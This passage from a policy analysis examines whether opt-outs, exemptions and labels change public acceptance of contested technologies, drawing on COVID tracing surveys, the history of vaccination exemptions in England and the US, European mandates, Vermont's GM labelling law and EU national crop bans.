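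Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung also concluded that policies might backfire among people who strongly opposed mandates or distrusted public health authorities, though this evidence came from what people said they intended to do. Results also varied between countries. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* links mandates to a temporary rise in daily doses in Italy and a continuing fall in Austria, but doesn't account for differences in information campaigns. Cornelia Betsch, who ran the 2016 game, also co-wrote a review of the field, *Vaccination mandates and their alternatives and complements* (Schmid, Boehm and colleagues, 2024). In the University of Erfurt's *Increasing Vaccination Rates*, she says that mandates can raise vaccination rates but often meet opposition.

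### A voluntary programme is not an opt-out

These comparisons help show how many people a right to refuse might influence. For Schmelz's app, that right could win over the 40% who agreed less under compulsion and lose the 12% who agreed more. The roughly half who gave the same answer either way would need some other reason to change their minds.

However, most of the voluntary policies in these experiments were closer to opt-in rules than to opt-outs, because people had to download the tracing app or ask for the vaccine. An opt-out app would be installed and running on every phone, and anyone who objected would have to find out how to remove it. People who dislike compulsion might also dislike that. In Schmelz and Bowles's model, such an app would also give others less reassurance, since people who kept it may not have noticed it.

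The compulsory versions did more than remove choice. Schmelz's app came with checks by the government, and the imaginary employers could presumably dismiss people who refused. Some of the opposition may have been to surveillance or punishment. An employer who screens applications with AI could deny applicants an opt-out without monitoring or punishing anyone, so the same loss of choice might provoke less anger.

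These experiments also provide little evidence about the signal effect, because researchers described policies as voluntary or compulsory but didn't test whether offering an opt-out makes a technology seem more dangerous. The nearest evidence comes from Albarracin and colleagues, who asked people to rate the benefits of vaccination. Average ratings were almost identical whether the employer required vaccination or left it to the individual (3.41 and 3.39 on their scale). That suggests people didn't treat a requirement as information about how good the vaccine was, at least in a short hypothetical scenario.

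### Adding an exit to a compulsory policy

The closest test of an opt-out from a technology is a British study, *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), which analysed answers from 1,810 people in March 2020 and another 1,446 in April. Each person read about one hypothetical tracking policy. Under the most severe policy, telecommunications companies would give the government tracking data on everyone with a mobile phone, "with no possibility to opt-out". The government could use the data to order people into quarantine and to locate, fine or arrest those who broke lockdown rules.

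More than 60% of those who read about this policy found it acceptable. The researchers asked those who found it unacceptable whether they would change their minds if the government deleted the data after six months, and whether they would do so if people could opt out of the data collection. Nearly 90% then accepted the policy in its original or a revised form, so about three-quarters of the objectors had changed their answer.

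The study's design exaggerates this result. Only objectors answered the extra questions, so measured support could rise but not fall. People who had accepted the policy might have liked it less with an opt-out, since participants judged the compulsory version slightly more effective than the voluntary ones, and tracking works better when more people take part. The objectors had also just said no, and may have felt it was polite to accept a concession. A fairer test would have assigned the opt-out at random and asked everyone the same question.

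Opting out would presumably also have spared people the fines and arrests that depended on the tracking data, so the option may have appealed to them more because of the police powers than because of the phone tracking. People who read about the severe policy were asked whether it was acceptable, while those who read about voluntary apps were asked whether they would use them. The nearly 90% support for the severe policy with an opt-out therefore can't be compared with the roughly 70% who said they would use a voluntary app.

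Researchers in other countries used the same scenarios. *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* (Garrett, White and colleagues, 2021) found that acceptance of compulsory tracking rose to 87% once objectors were offered a time limit and an opt-out. *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan* found that 67% to 73% of participants accepted the technologies before being offered any such conditions. The similar results show that the British answers weren't due to chance, but the studies all share the same one-way design.

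The Australian team also compared what people said they would do with what they did. Soon after the first surveys, the government released a voluntary app, COVIDSafe, and a law forbade anyone to force people to download it or discriminate against those who didn't. More than 60% had said they would use a hypothetical app much like it, but only 44% of people in later samples had downloaded it. People who never intended to download it most often gave privacy as their main reason. Other reasons included battery use, distrust of the government and doubts that the app would work. The legal right to refuse had not removed these concerns. Respondents were also more willing to compel others than to be compelled themselves. Two-thirds agreed that travellers arriving in Australia should have to use COVIDSafe, but only 54% would agree to download another country's app to enter that country.

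For vaccination, *Parental preferences for a mandatory vaccination scheme in England* tests the effect of adding an exemption more directly. Parents compared mandatory schemes with varying features, as in a conjoint experiment. Allowing religious as well as medical exemptions made a scheme slightly less attractive to them. Most parents may have had no use for a religious exemption and seen only the risk from other people's unvaccinated children. Financial incentives and penalties influenced their choices more than exemptions did.

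Some mandates offer regular testing instead of vaccination. Nigeria's government introduced such a rule for federal employees, and *I Would Rather Take the Vaccine Than Undergo Weekly Testing* reports on a survey of about 370 health workers. The policy had the support of 47.8% of them, while 52.2% preferred periodic testing and masks to vaccination, so some evidently wanted the alternative but didn't support the rule that offered it. The survey can't show whether the testing option won any support, because no respondent faced a mandate without that option. As the title suggests, if refusing means a test every week, some people will get vaccinated to avoid the tests, and their vaccination will look like consent to the policy.

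Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, studied 21 US states that banned requirements to prove vaccination between February and October 2021. They compared places close to a border where the policy changed, assuming the places were otherwise similar (a geographic regression discontinuity design). Bans that governors imposed by executive order increased first-dose vaccinations.

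Reactance theory would predict this if people had been refusing partly because they expected compulsion. Like a guaranteed opt-out, the ban protected people who refused, but there was no default enrolment to opt out of, and people still had to seek out vaccination. Residents who liked the governor may also have become more open to the vaccine because they took the order as a sign that someone on their side was looking after their interests. The same guarantee from an official they distrusted might not have had this effect.

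## Did exemptions from vaccination calm opposition, and at what cost?

Experiments measure people's first reaction to a policy, but opposition to compulsory vaccination has lasted for generations. In that time, governments have granted exemptions, made them easier to get and taken them away. England's exemption from smallpox vaccination eventually quietened the protests, but only in a later version that many more parents used. The US evidence shows more about vaccination rates than about protest. Germany and France have recently required more vaccination.

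### England creates an exemption that is hard to get

In 1853 Parliament required parents in England and Wales to have their infants vaccinated against smallpox. An 1867 amendment led to prosecutions and fines for parents who didn't. *An 'arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination'* (Newsom Kerr, 2025) describes how the prosecutions created sympathy for the parents and drew members to local anti-vaccination leagues. In Leicester in 1885, a crowd of at least 80,000 watched protesters hang an effigy of Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination. Fewer than 5% of infants missed the legal deadline for vaccination in 1873, but by the end of the century about a third of children were unvaccinated.

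In Gloucester, the local board responsible for enforcement stopped prosecuting parents in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85% of the city's children were unvaccinated. A smallpox epidemic in 1896 then killed 434 people. Frightened residents accepted nearly 35,000 vaccinations and revaccinations in two months, in a city of 42,000. Voters still opposed compulsion at the next election, and anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the city council and the enforcement board.

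Francis Bond, the doctor who led Gloucester's vaccination drive, concluded that prosecuting parents only helped anti-vaccination campaigners. He supported an exemption as a way to "disarm the objectors". He thought determined opponents would take it and lose their claim to martyrdom, while indifferent parents wouldn't go to the trouble and could still be prosecuted. The Vaccination Act of 1898 followed much the same logic, letting parents escape the penalties by declaring a conscientious objection before a magistrate.

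Vaccination rose almost at once. Officials received 669,349 certificates of successful vaccination in 1899, up 33.8% from the year before, according to Hansard (1900), the official record of Parliament. That increase overstates the Act's effect, probably because it includes older children who were catching up. Vaccinations as a share of births rose from 61.0% in 1898 to 66.4% in 1899 and 75.8% in 1905, according to a longer series in Hansard's *Small-pox and Vaccination*.

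Certificates of conscientious objection fell from 203,413 in 1898 to 32,341 in 1899 (Hansard, 1902). Many of the first year's certificates probably went to families who had been breaking the law for some time. *The Hospital*, a medical weekly, reported in *The Government and Vaccination* that more than 3.2 million children born since 1885 had never been vaccinated. It counted 239,000 exemptions, more than Hansard did, but these covered only about 7% of those children.

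The Act that introduced the exemption also made other changes that could explain the rise in vaccination. Doctors now vaccinated children at home, whereas parents had previously had to take them to a public station and wait. A new vaccine removed the risk of passing infections from one child's arm to another's. Vaccination officers could also prosecute without the permission of local boards, many of which had refused to enforce the law. Henry Chaplin, the minister responsible, thought this last change had contributed most to the rise. The Spectator's *Vaccination Prospects* gave more credit to the home visits, because they made vaccination seem respectable to families who had associated the public stations with poor relief.

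Smallpox killed 2,464 people in 1902, more than half of them in London, and that epidemic helped raise vaccination. But it can't explain why the rise began in 1899, when smallpox killed only 174 people. Vaccination therefore rose while a demanding exemption was in force, but the figures don't show that the exemption caused any of the rise.

Whatever its effect on parents' feelings, the exemption won the votes needed to pass a stricter law. According to The Spectator, the government had tried to keep it out of the bill, but the House of Commons refused to strengthen enforcement without it. Ministers had to accept the exemption or lose the home visits and the independent officers.

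The exemption did not end the protests. In 1899 the National Anti-Vaccination League appealed for £5,000 to fight Bond's pro-vaccination group, whose annual budget exceeded £200 only once. The exemption also created a new grievance, because parents now depended on a magistrate's opinion of them. Durbach notes in *Class, Gender, and the Conscientious Objector to Vaccination, 1898–1907* (2002) that magistrates did not stay neutral on vaccination. Most applicants were working class and many were women, and their applications set off a national argument about who was entitled to claim a conscience.

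After the Liberals won the 1906 general election, 174 of their 397 MPs signed a petition to abolish compulsory vaccination, according to The Conversation's *Victorian Britain had its own anti-vaxxers*. The new government rejected abolition but offered a compromise. From January 1908, parents could post the vaccination officer a signed declaration that they believed vaccination would harm their child's health, instead of having to satisfy a magistrate in public. *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907), an article in *The Hospital*, put the cost of doing so at 1 to 1.5 shillings.

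### What happened when refusing became easy

Exemptions nearly tripled in a year, from 57,675 in 1907 to 162,799 in 1908, and reached 275,929 in 1912 (Hansard, 1914). The table compares exemptions with vaccinations, using the long Hansard series, the exemption rates in Hansard (1913) and Durbach's figure for 1899. The 1905 exemption rate is estimated from the number of certificates. The last column covers all remaining infants, including those who died and those whose parents ignored the law.

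| Year | Vaccinated (% of births) | Exempt (% of births) | Neither (% of births) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 66.4 | 3.5 | 30.1 |
| 1905 | 75.8 | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| 1907 | 70.9 | 6.3 | 22.8 |
| 1908 | 63.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 |
| 1910 | 55.9 | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| 1912 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 18.3 |

Between 1907 and 1912, exemptions rose by 25.3 percentage points, while vaccination fell by 20.8 and the last column by only 4.5, part of which may reflect falling infant mortality. Roughly four-fifths of the additional exemptions therefore correspond to lost vaccinations. If the easier exemption had only given legal cover to parents who were already evading vaccination, the last column would have shrunk by about as much as exemptions grew.

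The pattern was similar in London. London County Council (1913) counted the children whose vaccination status officials could not ultimately establish, the closest we have to a measure of how many parents avoided vaccination without claiming an exemption. These children made up 21.2% of births in 1906 and 20.9% in 1912. Over the same six years, exemptions in London rose from 1.5% to 20.0%. The parents who had been evading vaccination seem to have kept doing so, while a new group claimed exemptions by post.

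Some of this would have happened anyway. Vaccination had peaked in 1905 and fallen by nearly five points before the new rule took effect, and exemptions had begun to rise slowly. Memories of the 1902 epidemic were fading, and politics had turned against compulsion. But the timing of the jump is hard to explain without the change in procedure. The *Report on the sanitary condition of the Hackney District* (1911) shows that the number of certificates in that London district stayed fairly constant as long as parents had to face a magistrate, and began to rise once a declaration was enough. In neighbouring Islington, exemptions rose from 123 in 1906 to 588 in 1908, and the borough's *Fifty-fourth annual report on the health and sanitary condition* (1909) said the new Act was certainly the cause.

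Bond had hoped that the effort of applying would separate parents with strong objections from parents with weak ones. The magistrate's hearing kept the number of exemptions down, but it humiliated the people who cared most, and they went on campaigning. The declaration gave those people what they wanted, but it also suited parents who had no strong objection to vaccination and just wanted to avoid a sore arm and a fretful baby. Newsom Kerr observes that avoiding vaccination had in effect become easier than complying.

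The organised movement then shrank. The National Anti-Vaccination League's donations and activity fell sharply after its victory in 1907. Arthur Drury, a vaccinator who had succeeded Bond as the movement's chief critic, thought it was "suffering from the want of persecution". McPherson (2021) reports in *War of conscience* that other anti-vaccination societies closed after the exemption was introduced. The League survived, and during the First World War it took up a new cause, opposing typhoid inoculation for soldiers.

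Refusal kept growing without much help from campaigners. Declarations of objection reached 47.4% of births in 1932, according to Hansard (1934), and more than 80% of Gloucester's infants went unvaccinated throughout the 1920s. Newsom Kerr concludes that neither the anti-vaccination campaign nor its opponents decisively influenced how many parents vaccinated their children. Small protests therefore didn't mean that England had accepted vaccination, because uptake was falling.

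Few people died of smallpox as vaccination fell. The disease killed 30 people or fewer in every year from 1906 to 1922, and five in 1921, when 38.3% of infants were vaccinated. Newsom Kerr suggests that England "got lucky", because later outbreaks were of a mild form of the disease. Durbach cites research that attributes much of the earlier decline of smallpox in London to isolating patients, notifying the authorities of cases and inspecting ports. The same fall in vaccination could have been far more dangerous with a more contagious disease or without those other defences.

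### Easy and difficult exemptions in the United States

US states require children to have certain vaccines before they start school. Every state excuses children who can't safely have a vaccine, and most also grant non-medical exemptions to parents with religious or personal objections. The procedure for getting a non-medical exemption varies as much as it did between the two English Acts. Some states have required notarised paperwork or a visit to the health department, while others have required only a letter signed by a parent.

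In *Nonmedical exemptions to school immunization requirements*, Omer, Pan and colleagues (2006) compared US states' exemption rules with their rates of whooping cough, a disease that never stopped circulating in the country. States with easy exemptions had about 50% more cases than stricter ones, according to a news report reprinted by the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2006). The gap was similar between states that allowed exemptions for personal beliefs and those that allowed only religious ones. HealthDay's *As Parents Nix Vaccine, Childhood Whooping Cough Increases* (2006), discussing the spread of personal-belief exemptions, reports that the study's average exemption rate rose from 0.99% in 1991 to 2.54% in 2004.

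Later research found the same pattern. Salmon and Omer (2013) report that non-medical exemptions rose over two decades, especially in states that accepted philosophical objections or made the paperwork easy. *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage* found that from 2016 to 2024, states with more non-medical exemptions had markedly lower coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

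These comparisons can't show how much the rules matter, because states where many parents distrust vaccines have more reason to make exemptions easy, and would probably have lower vaccination under any law. *Social Identities and Vaccine Exemptions in the United States* found that non-medical exemptions were more common among children whose parents were white, less educated, religious but not highly active in their religion, or identified as hesitant about vaccines. A state with more such parents will have more exemptions whatever paperwork it requires.

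### Taking an exemption away

Comparing a state before and after it changes its law is a better test, because most of the population stays the same. California is the best-studied case. In 2015, after ten years of falling vaccination, the state had a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* cites a review that attributed two-thirds of the cases to people who were unvaccinated or partly vaccinated because of personal-belief exemptions. The legislature abolished non-medical exemptions that year, starting with the 2016–17 school year.

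*The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* used a method called synthetic control to compare California with a weighted combination of other states that had similar trends before the repeal. It also compared California counties with counties elsewhere. The repeal was associated with higher vaccination coverage in both comparisons.

But the repeal wasn't the only change. *Vaccination Coverage for Selected Vaccines, Exemption Rates, and Provisional Enrollment*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, shows MMR coverage of 97.3% among California kindergartners in the first year. California had also cut the share of kindergartners whom schools admitted provisionally, before they had completed their vaccinations, from 4.4% to 1.9%. Schools could have achieved that part of the gain by following up with parents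 who had never objected. Other parents had presumably changed their minds because of the outbreak, and since 2014 the state had required parents to discuss vaccination with a health practitioner before claiming an exemption.

Some parents obtained medical exemptions instead. These rose from about 0.2% of California kindergartners before the repeal to about 0.7% two years later, as some doctors granted them on doubtful grounds. The increase replaced only a minority of the abolished exemptions. The study of homeschooling rates found no noticeable shift to home education.

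New York abolished its non-medical exemptions in 2019, also after a measles outbreak, but medical exemptions did not rise in their place. Before the repeal, 0.2% of public school students had medical exemptions. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* found that this share fell by 0.1 percentage points in the first year and kept falling slightly, while vaccination coverage rose. New York had tightened its criteria for medical exemptions at about the same time as the repeal, which California did only later. Ending non-medical exemptions therefore led people to use medical ones mainly where those were easy to get.

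Repeal provoked protest. Opponents of the California law tried to force a referendum on it but failed to collect enough signatures. When legislators moved to restrict medical exemptions in 2019, demonstrators repeatedly disrupted proceedings at the state capitol, and one threw blood onto senators from the public gallery. We would expect this reaction if exemptions entrench opposition. But the protests don't show that the exemption had made opponents stronger, because a state that had never offered one might have faced the same people years earlier.

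Mississippi and West Virginia had long refused to allow non-medical exemptions. As late as 2022, *Geographic disparities and predictors of vaccination exemptions in Florida* listed them among only five states without any, alongside California, New York and Maine. Opposition persisted there even though opponents had no legal right to an exemption to defend. Parents sued Mississippi, and in April 2023 a federal judge ordered the state to offer a religious exemption, which it did from that July.

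In West Virginia, the dispute has divided state institutions. Governor Patrick Morrisey ordered officials to grant religious exemptions in January 2025, but the House of Delegates voted down a bill to put them into law, and the state board of education told schools to keep following the existing statute. In late 2025 a county judge ruled for parents who wanted exemptions, and the state supreme court put that ruling on hold. Even without an existing right to defend, families who wanted to refuse vaccination had organised to win one.

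### Rising exemptions under unchanged rules

Exemptions have spread since the pandemic even where the law stayed the same. *Coverage with Selected Vaccines and Exemption from School Vaccine Requirements* (Seither, Yusuf and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.0% of US kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine in 2022–23, up 0.4 percentage points in a year. Exemptions rose in 41 states and exceeded 5% in ten. Most of the states where exemptions rose had not recently relaxed their rules, so demand for exemptions must have grown. By 2024–25 the CDC's national figure was 3.6%, and 17 states were above 5%.

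This makes it harder to tell what an exemption law does by itself. A lenient rule may have little effect while nearly all parents want the vaccine, but a large effect after trust collapses. A study that measured the effect of easy exemptions in 2004 could understate their effect in 2024. A rise in exemptions since 2020 also doesn't prove that the right to refuse turned anyone against vaccines, because the pandemic, the fights over COVID-19 vaccine mandates and a wider loss of trust in public health happened in the same years.

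Exemptions do not account for all the missing vaccinations. Coverage among kindergartners fell from 95% in 2019–20 to about 93% in 2021–22, when only 2.6% had an exemption. In 2022–23, 6.9% had not completed their MMR vaccinations, more than twice the share with an exemption from any vaccine, so at least half of these under-vaccinated children had no exemption. As with London's unaccounted-for infants, some of their families had missed appointments, lost records or never replied to the school. Abolishing exemptions would not get these children vaccinated unless schools also followed up.

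Exemptions matter more for outbreaks than the national average suggests, because they cluster. The CDC counted more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over three decades. The largest outbreak that year, in which state officials recorded 762 cases, centred on Gaines County in West Texas, where nearly 14% of schoolchildren had an exemption from at least one vaccine. Legal exemptions only partly explain that outbreak. The disease spread mainly through a close-knit Mennonite community in which many children attended small private schools or learned at home, so public school rules did not reach them in practice.

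### Germany and France require more

Germany had no general childhood mandate when it made measles vaccination compulsory in March 2020. Children need proof of immunity to attend kindergarten or school, as do staff in many institutions. The only exemptions are for medical reasons or for people who have already had measles. Parents who don't comply can lose their child's place in preschool childcare or face a fine of up to €2,500. All other vaccines stayed voluntary, so anger at the mandate could reduce uptake of them, as it had in Betsch and Böhm's game.

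Neufeind, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,863 parents six months after the measles vaccine mandate took effect (*How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities*). About 74% agreed that the vaccine should be compulsory for children in school and kindergarten, and 12% disagreed. On questions measuring reactance, 14% were clearly on the angry side of the scale.

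The angrier parents were, the less they intended to have their children vaccinated against other diseases. On five-point scales, each additional point of anger was associated with about half a point less willingness to accept a booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. Parents who already distrust vaccines are likely to resent a mandate and to refuse boosters, so anger and refusal would be correlated even if the mandate had changed nothing. When Neufeind and colleagues controlled for parents' confidence in vaccines and similar attitudes, the difference shrank to a quarter of a point. Even so, a single survey taken after the law can't show what the same parents would have done without it.

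Official records are the better test, and in the early ones, infant coverage with the voluntary vaccines against diphtheria and meningococcal C disease did not fall in 2020. Neufeind and colleagues suggest that some angry parents may have skipped voluntary vaccines while others agreed to them when they took a child to the doctor for the compulsory one, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The mandate had also barely taken effect, because children already in childcare or school eventually had until July 2022 to comply.

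The survey also found that parents with less education or lower incomes knew less about both the vaccine and the mandate, so they risked penalties under a rule they didn't fully understand. An exemption might not have helped them, since they would have needed to know about that too.

France, where distrust of vaccines was among the highest in the world, went further and extended its childhood requirements from three vaccines to eleven for children born from January 2018, with no exemption for parents' beliefs. Neufeind and colleagues note that vaccination rose afterwards, as it did in Italy and Australia when they tightened their rules. The vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, stayed voluntary in France, and its uptake kept rising. International surveys also found signs that confidence in vaccines was improving there by the end of the decade.

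The French government had held a public consultation and provided detailed information about the vaccines before the mandate, so the results can't be credited to the mandate alone. Measles outbreaks may also have changed some minds. Still, the French experience is evidence against the idea that removing choice necessarily hardens a sceptical public. Any reactance was too small to show up in national vaccination figures in either country.

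An exemption for beliefs might have calmed the 14% of German parents who were angry about the measles mandate. It would also have excused the families least inclined to vaccinate, and the mandate was the only rule that might still get their children to a doctor. In the survey, infants whose parents were angry about the mandate were less likely to have had the voluntary vaccines against pneumococcal disease, whooping cough and polio.

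## Did labels and national opt-outs make genetically modified food more acceptable?

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have changed directly rather than through breeding. In practice, shoppers can refuse it only if they can tell which products contain it, so some governments have required labels. Others have banned growing GM crops, which is a collective refusal, like a town keeping out a data centre. After Vermont made labels mandatory, opposition to GM food fell there, though perhaps only briefly. In Europe, national bans ended a long legal dispute but did not make governments more willing to approve new crops.

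### Do shoppers take a label as a warning?

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) note in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* that most Americans tell pollsters they want labels on GM food, but voters have rejected them in state ballots. Many scientific organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also opposed mandatory labels. A common worry was that shoppers would take the labels as a warning. Others expected labels to reassure people by giving them a sense of control.

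In *GMO labels*, Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist at Purdue University, recalls initially agreeing with scholars such as Cass Sunstein that mandatory labels would increase concern about GM food. He and the economist Marco Costanigro then tested the idea in a series of survey experiments and found little evidence that a label in itself made people more or less averse to GM food.

Those experiments measured attitudes, and Lusk warned against concluding from them that mandatory labels would do no economic harm. A label can leave everyone's opinion unchanged and still reduce sales, because shoppers who already disliked GM food can now avoid it. If retailers then stop stocking the product, shoppers who didn't mind it lose the option to buy it.

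### Vermont's 27 days

A law Vermont passed in 2014 required food companies to label genetically modified food "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering" from July 1, 2016. On July 27, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's, so the labels were compulsory for less than four weeks, although they stayed on some packaging for months.

Jane Kolodinsky, an economist at the University of Vermont, had been surveying Vermonters about GM food by phone, and her data suggested that opposition had fallen after the labels arrived. Lusk, who had been running a national online survey, doubted it, so the two pooled their data to check. They used 7,871 responses from five rounds of surveys, three before the labels (March 2014, 2015 and 2016) and two after (November 2016 and March 2017). Purdue University's *Ag economists* (2018) reported that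 opposition had fallen during the 27 days, but none of these surveys took place then.

Both surveys used a five-point scale, but the Vermont question measured acceptance, while the national one was closer to measuring perceived risk. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed the use of GM organisms in the food supply, from 1 ("strongly support") to 5 ("strongly oppose"). People elsewhere said how concerned they were that GM food in what they would eat over the next two weeks posed a health hazard, from 1 ("very unconcerned") to 5 ("very concerned").

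Vermont's average fell from 3.854 before the labels to 3.617 after them. The average elsewhere went from 3.229 to 3.273. (A press release from the University of Vermont described this as a continuing rise in opposition nationwide, but the change is too small to distinguish from chance.) To estimate the effect of the labels, Kolodinsky and Lusk subtracted the national change from Vermont's, a method called difference-in-differences:

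(3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229) = −0.281.

The calculation assumes that without labels, average opposition in Vermont would have changed by the same amount as in the rest of the country. On that assumption, the labels reduced opposition by just over a quarter of a point. Adjusting for respondents' age, education, income, politics and other characteristics made little difference to the estimate.

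### What fell by 19%

The study became known for a larger figure, a 19% reduction in opposition. This doesn't mean that 19% of opponents changed their minds, or that the share of people opposed to GM food fell by 19%. Kolodinsky and Lusk took it from a version of their model in which Vermont and the rest of the country could follow separate trends. That version put the drop at 0.594 points, which they divided by 3.077, the average it predicted for Vermont after labelling:

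0.594 / 3.077 ≈ 19%.

Such a percentage means little because the numbers assigned to the answers are arbitrary. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, every average would have been one point lower and the same drop would have been 29% (0.594 / 2.077). Dividing the simpler estimate, 0.281, by Vermont's actual average after labelling gives 8%.

Opposition to genetically modified food fell by between a quarter and six-tenths of one step on the scale, where a full step is the distance from "strongly oppose" to "oppose". After the labels, the average Vermonter was still on the opposed side of neutral. Lusk wrote that the labels seemed to make people somewhat less opposed, and that nobody should expect them to create sudden support.

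### Was the fall real, and did it last?

The size of the fall depends heavily on which surveys we compare. The table gives the average for each round.

| Survey | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of US (concern) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

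Opposition in Vermont jumped just before the labels, dropped sharply just after them, and by March 2017 was almost back to its 2014 level. The gap between Vermont and the rest of the country was about the same in the last survey as in the first. The labels may have calmed people for a few months, or March 2016 may have been an unusual moment. The model with separate trends doesn't help to show which explanation is right, because it treats both the jump before the labels and the rebound after November as part of a long-term rise in Vermont, which makes the drop between them look bigger.

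In March 2016, Congress was debating whether to override Vermont's labeling law, which could have angered Vermonters who wanted labels. Their opposition to genetically modified food might have eased once the debate was over, whether or not they ever read a label. Kolodinsky and Lusk point out that Vermont had no ballot campaign on the issue, and they found no significant change in the share of Vermonters who had looked for or noticed information about genetic engineering. This counts against increased publicity as the explanation. But the lack of change also casts some doubt on the labels as the explanation, because we might expect more people to report noticing information once it was printed on their food.

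The study is also limited because only one state, Vermont, changed its policy. Its thousands of respondents allow a precise estimate of how much Vermont's average moved relative to the national one, but they can't rule out some other local cause of the change.

Each survey kept the same question and method throughout, so the difference between the two surveys would matter mainly if events affected answers to their questions differently. Someone who resents seed companies, for example, might oppose GM food without worrying about its health effects, so national answers about health hazards may not reliably indicate how Vermonters' opposition would otherwise have changed. The share of the Vermont sample under 35 also rose from 6% to 14%, although the adjustment for age should correct for most of that.

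Nobody asked respondents whether the labels made them feel more in control. Kolodinsky and Lusk say a greater sense of control could explain their result, but the study can't establish this, and greater trust might explain the result equally well. The study is better evidence against the theory that labels act as warnings than for the value of an opt-out. If labels had frightened people, opposition should have risen, but it didn't in any version of the analysis.

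The effect of the federal rule that replaced Vermont's law is harder to measure because it became mandatory nationwide in January 2022, leaving no state without labels for comparison. The rule also lets companies use the less familiar word "bioengineered" or a code that shoppers scan with their phones. Shoppers who don't scan the code get no warning and no way to avoid the product, so a lack of opposition under this rule wouldn't show that people accept plainly labelled food.

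### Europe lets countries refuse

The European Union (EU) approves GM crops for all its member countries together. Before 2015, a country that wanted to ban an approved crop generally needed new scientific evidence of possible harm. Several countries banned crops on this basis, according to World Grain. The European Food Safety Authority found that the science didn't justify the bans, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, let them continue.

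Governments that disliked GM crops because of their effect on small farms or the landscape had to argue about safety instead. Because they had no secure right to keep a crop out of their own countries, they also had good reason to vote against approving it for anyone. The votes often ended in deadlock because approval and rejection each needed a large majority, which neither side could reach.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) let countries ban the growing of a GM crop but left the EU's safety assessment unchanged. According to its preamble, decisions on GM crops had become difficult, and legislators hoped national flexibility would improve the approval process. In theory, governments that could ban a crop at home would have less reason to block its approval across the EU.

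A government can refuse a GM crop in two ways. While an application is under review, it can ask, without giving a reason, for the company to leave its territory out of the application. If the company doesn't object within 30 days, the approval excludes that territory. Once the EU has approved a crop, a government can still pass its own ban, but its reasons must be distinct from the risks the EU has already assessed. These can include land use, town planning, effects on the local economy and the difficulty of keeping GM and other crops apart. The government must send the Commission a draft at least 75 days before adopting the ban.

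The opt-out covers only planting, so a country that bans GM maize from its fields can't use the directive to stop imports of the grain. In a press release from the Council of the EU (2015), Latvia's agriculture minister, Jānis Dūklavs, said that the rules gave member states "the freedom of choice". That choice belongs to governments rather than farmers, who can't plant the crop if their country opts out and have no individual right to stop a neighbour from planting it if their country stays in.

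Governments had until October 3, 2015 to opt out of growing genetically modified crops that the EU had already approved or was considering. Nineteen countries did so for all or part of their territory, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). Germany, France, Italy and Poland were among them. *15 EU nations opt to stay GMO-free* (2015) reports that Belgium asked to exclude only Wallonia, while the UK sought a ban for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not England.

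### Did the opt-out settle the conflict?

None of the five countries then growing GM maize opted out, so the directive did not immediately change what farmers grew. Its supporters hoped it would change the politics. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *EU rules for GMO opt-out may open door to case-by-case approvals* (2015) predicted a move away from "trench warfare" between supporters and opponents of GM crops. Countries could opt back in at any time, so governments might start to judge each crop on its merits.

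The bargain does not appear to have stopped governments with a secure ban at home from blocking crops for others. When governments voted in early 2017 on two more varieties of GM maize, more voted against than in favour, and neither side had the majority it needed. In the decade after the directive, the EU approved no new GM crop for planting.

Cultivation also shrank, and by 2017 only Spain and Portugal still grew GM maize. The three countries that had stopped since 2015 (the Czech Republic, Romania and Slovakia) had not opted out, so national bans can't explain the decline. A statement from opponents of GM crops, carried by the campaign site GMWatch in *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, attributes the crops' scarcity in Europe to consumer and market resistance. The statement is partisan, but its explanation is plausible, since farmers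 have little reason to plant a crop that buyers don't want.

The directive settled the legal dispute. Governments no longer had to present objections about farming or landscape as evidence of danger, and the Commission no longer had to tolerate bans that its own scientists rejected. Companies also accepted the opt-outs, since they gave up little by leaving markets where they didn't expect to sell anything. Germany asked for its whole territory to be excluded from every pending application, and no applicant objected, according to *National prohibitions*, a page from BVL, the German agency responsible.

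A less hopeful reading of the same facts is that the directive entrenched the bans. Governments no longer needed new evidence of harm to ban a crop. They only had to request an exclusion, which could last as long as the crop's approval. The procedure for opting back in is simple, but a minister who requested it would have to reopen the debate and take the blame.

It is harder to say that the directive entrenched public opposition, since many of these governments had already resisted GM crops for years. But the voting record is evidence against the idea that governments stop opposing a technology once they can securely opt out of it. Some may have worried about pollen and seed crossing borders, and the directive requires countries that grow GM crops to take precautions near those borders. Others probably saw no benefit in voting for a crop that their own voters disliked.

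### Gene-edited plants and a narrower right to refuse

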